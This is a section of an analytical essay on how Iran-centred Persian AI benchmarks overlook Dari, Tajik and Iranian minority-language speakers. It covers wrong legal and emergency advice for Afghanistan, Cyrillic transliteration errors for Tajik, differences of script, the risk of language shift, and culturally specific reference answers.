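### Speakers of Dari, Tajik and Iran's other languages

PersianMMLU, FarsEval-PKBETS and the doctoral exams all come from Iran, so even a score of 95 percent on all of them would not show how well a model serves someone in Herat or Dushanbe.

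Dari speakers can use Persian tools because formal Dari and formal Iranian Persian are so close, so their losses are smaller and harder to notice. A chatbot may use the Iranian word for "university" with a student in Kabul, which is only irritating. Answers that are correct for Iran but wrong for Afghanistan are more serious. FarsEval-PKBETS has 100 questions about the Iranian constitution and 200 about other areas of law, and a model tuned to do well on them might give an Afghan tenant advice based on Iranian law. A model that tells people in Herat to call 115, Iran's ambulance number, would be dangerous. Because language classifiers often label Dari as Iranian Persian, developers may not even know how much Dari their model has seen.

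Tajik speakers can't read a Persian answer unless software converts it into Cyrillic. Merchant and Tang's converter gets about 5 percent of the characters wrong in that direction. If the errors were spread randomly, about 23 percent of five-letter words (1 − 0.95⁵) would contain at least one. They probably cluster in names and rare words, so the real share should be lower, but readers would still see mistakes in many sentences. A model trained on enough Tajik text can avoid these errors by writing Tajik directly.

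Iran also has millions of people whose first language is Azerbaijani, Kurdish, Luri, Balochi or another minority language. Persian is the language of school, so most younger speakers can use Persian tools. Older people with little schooling are the most likely to be left out, and they need speech tools more than text tools. Persian now has speech collections of hundreds or thousands of hours, according to Mortazavi and colleagues, but these are of little use to someone who speaks only Balochi.

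Language tools built in one country are less useful to people in another who write the same language in a different script. Azerbaijani speakers in Iran use the Perso-Arabic script, while the Republic of Azerbaijan uses Latin letters, so a spelling checker built on text from Baku can't check what people write in Tabriz. Kurdish is similarly divided between the Latin letters common in Turkey and the Arabic-based script of Iran and Iraq.

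Better Persian technology could make things harder for languages such as Kurdish. If chatbots, keyboard suggestions and homework helpers work well in Persian and badly in Kurdish, Kurdish parents have one more reason to write to their children in Persian. That would leave less Kurdish text online for training future models. It is hard to say how strong this effect is compared with school and work, which already push people towards Persian.

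These speakers also have the least say in which answers count as correct. Shamsfard and colleagues, who are based mainly in Tehran, had funding from Iran's National Artificial Intelligence Organization. They set the reference answers on ethics according to Iranian norms, and their questions on religion concentrate on Shia Islam. They also included questions meant to reveal bias against other sects and religions. But many Kurds and Baluch in Iran are Sunni, and they might disagree with some of the reference answers.

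A separate test for each language would be an inexpensive way to start. Four hundred questions written by speakers of the language would be enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about five percentage points. Shamsfard and colleagues wrote 400 questions on general knowledge about Iran alone.
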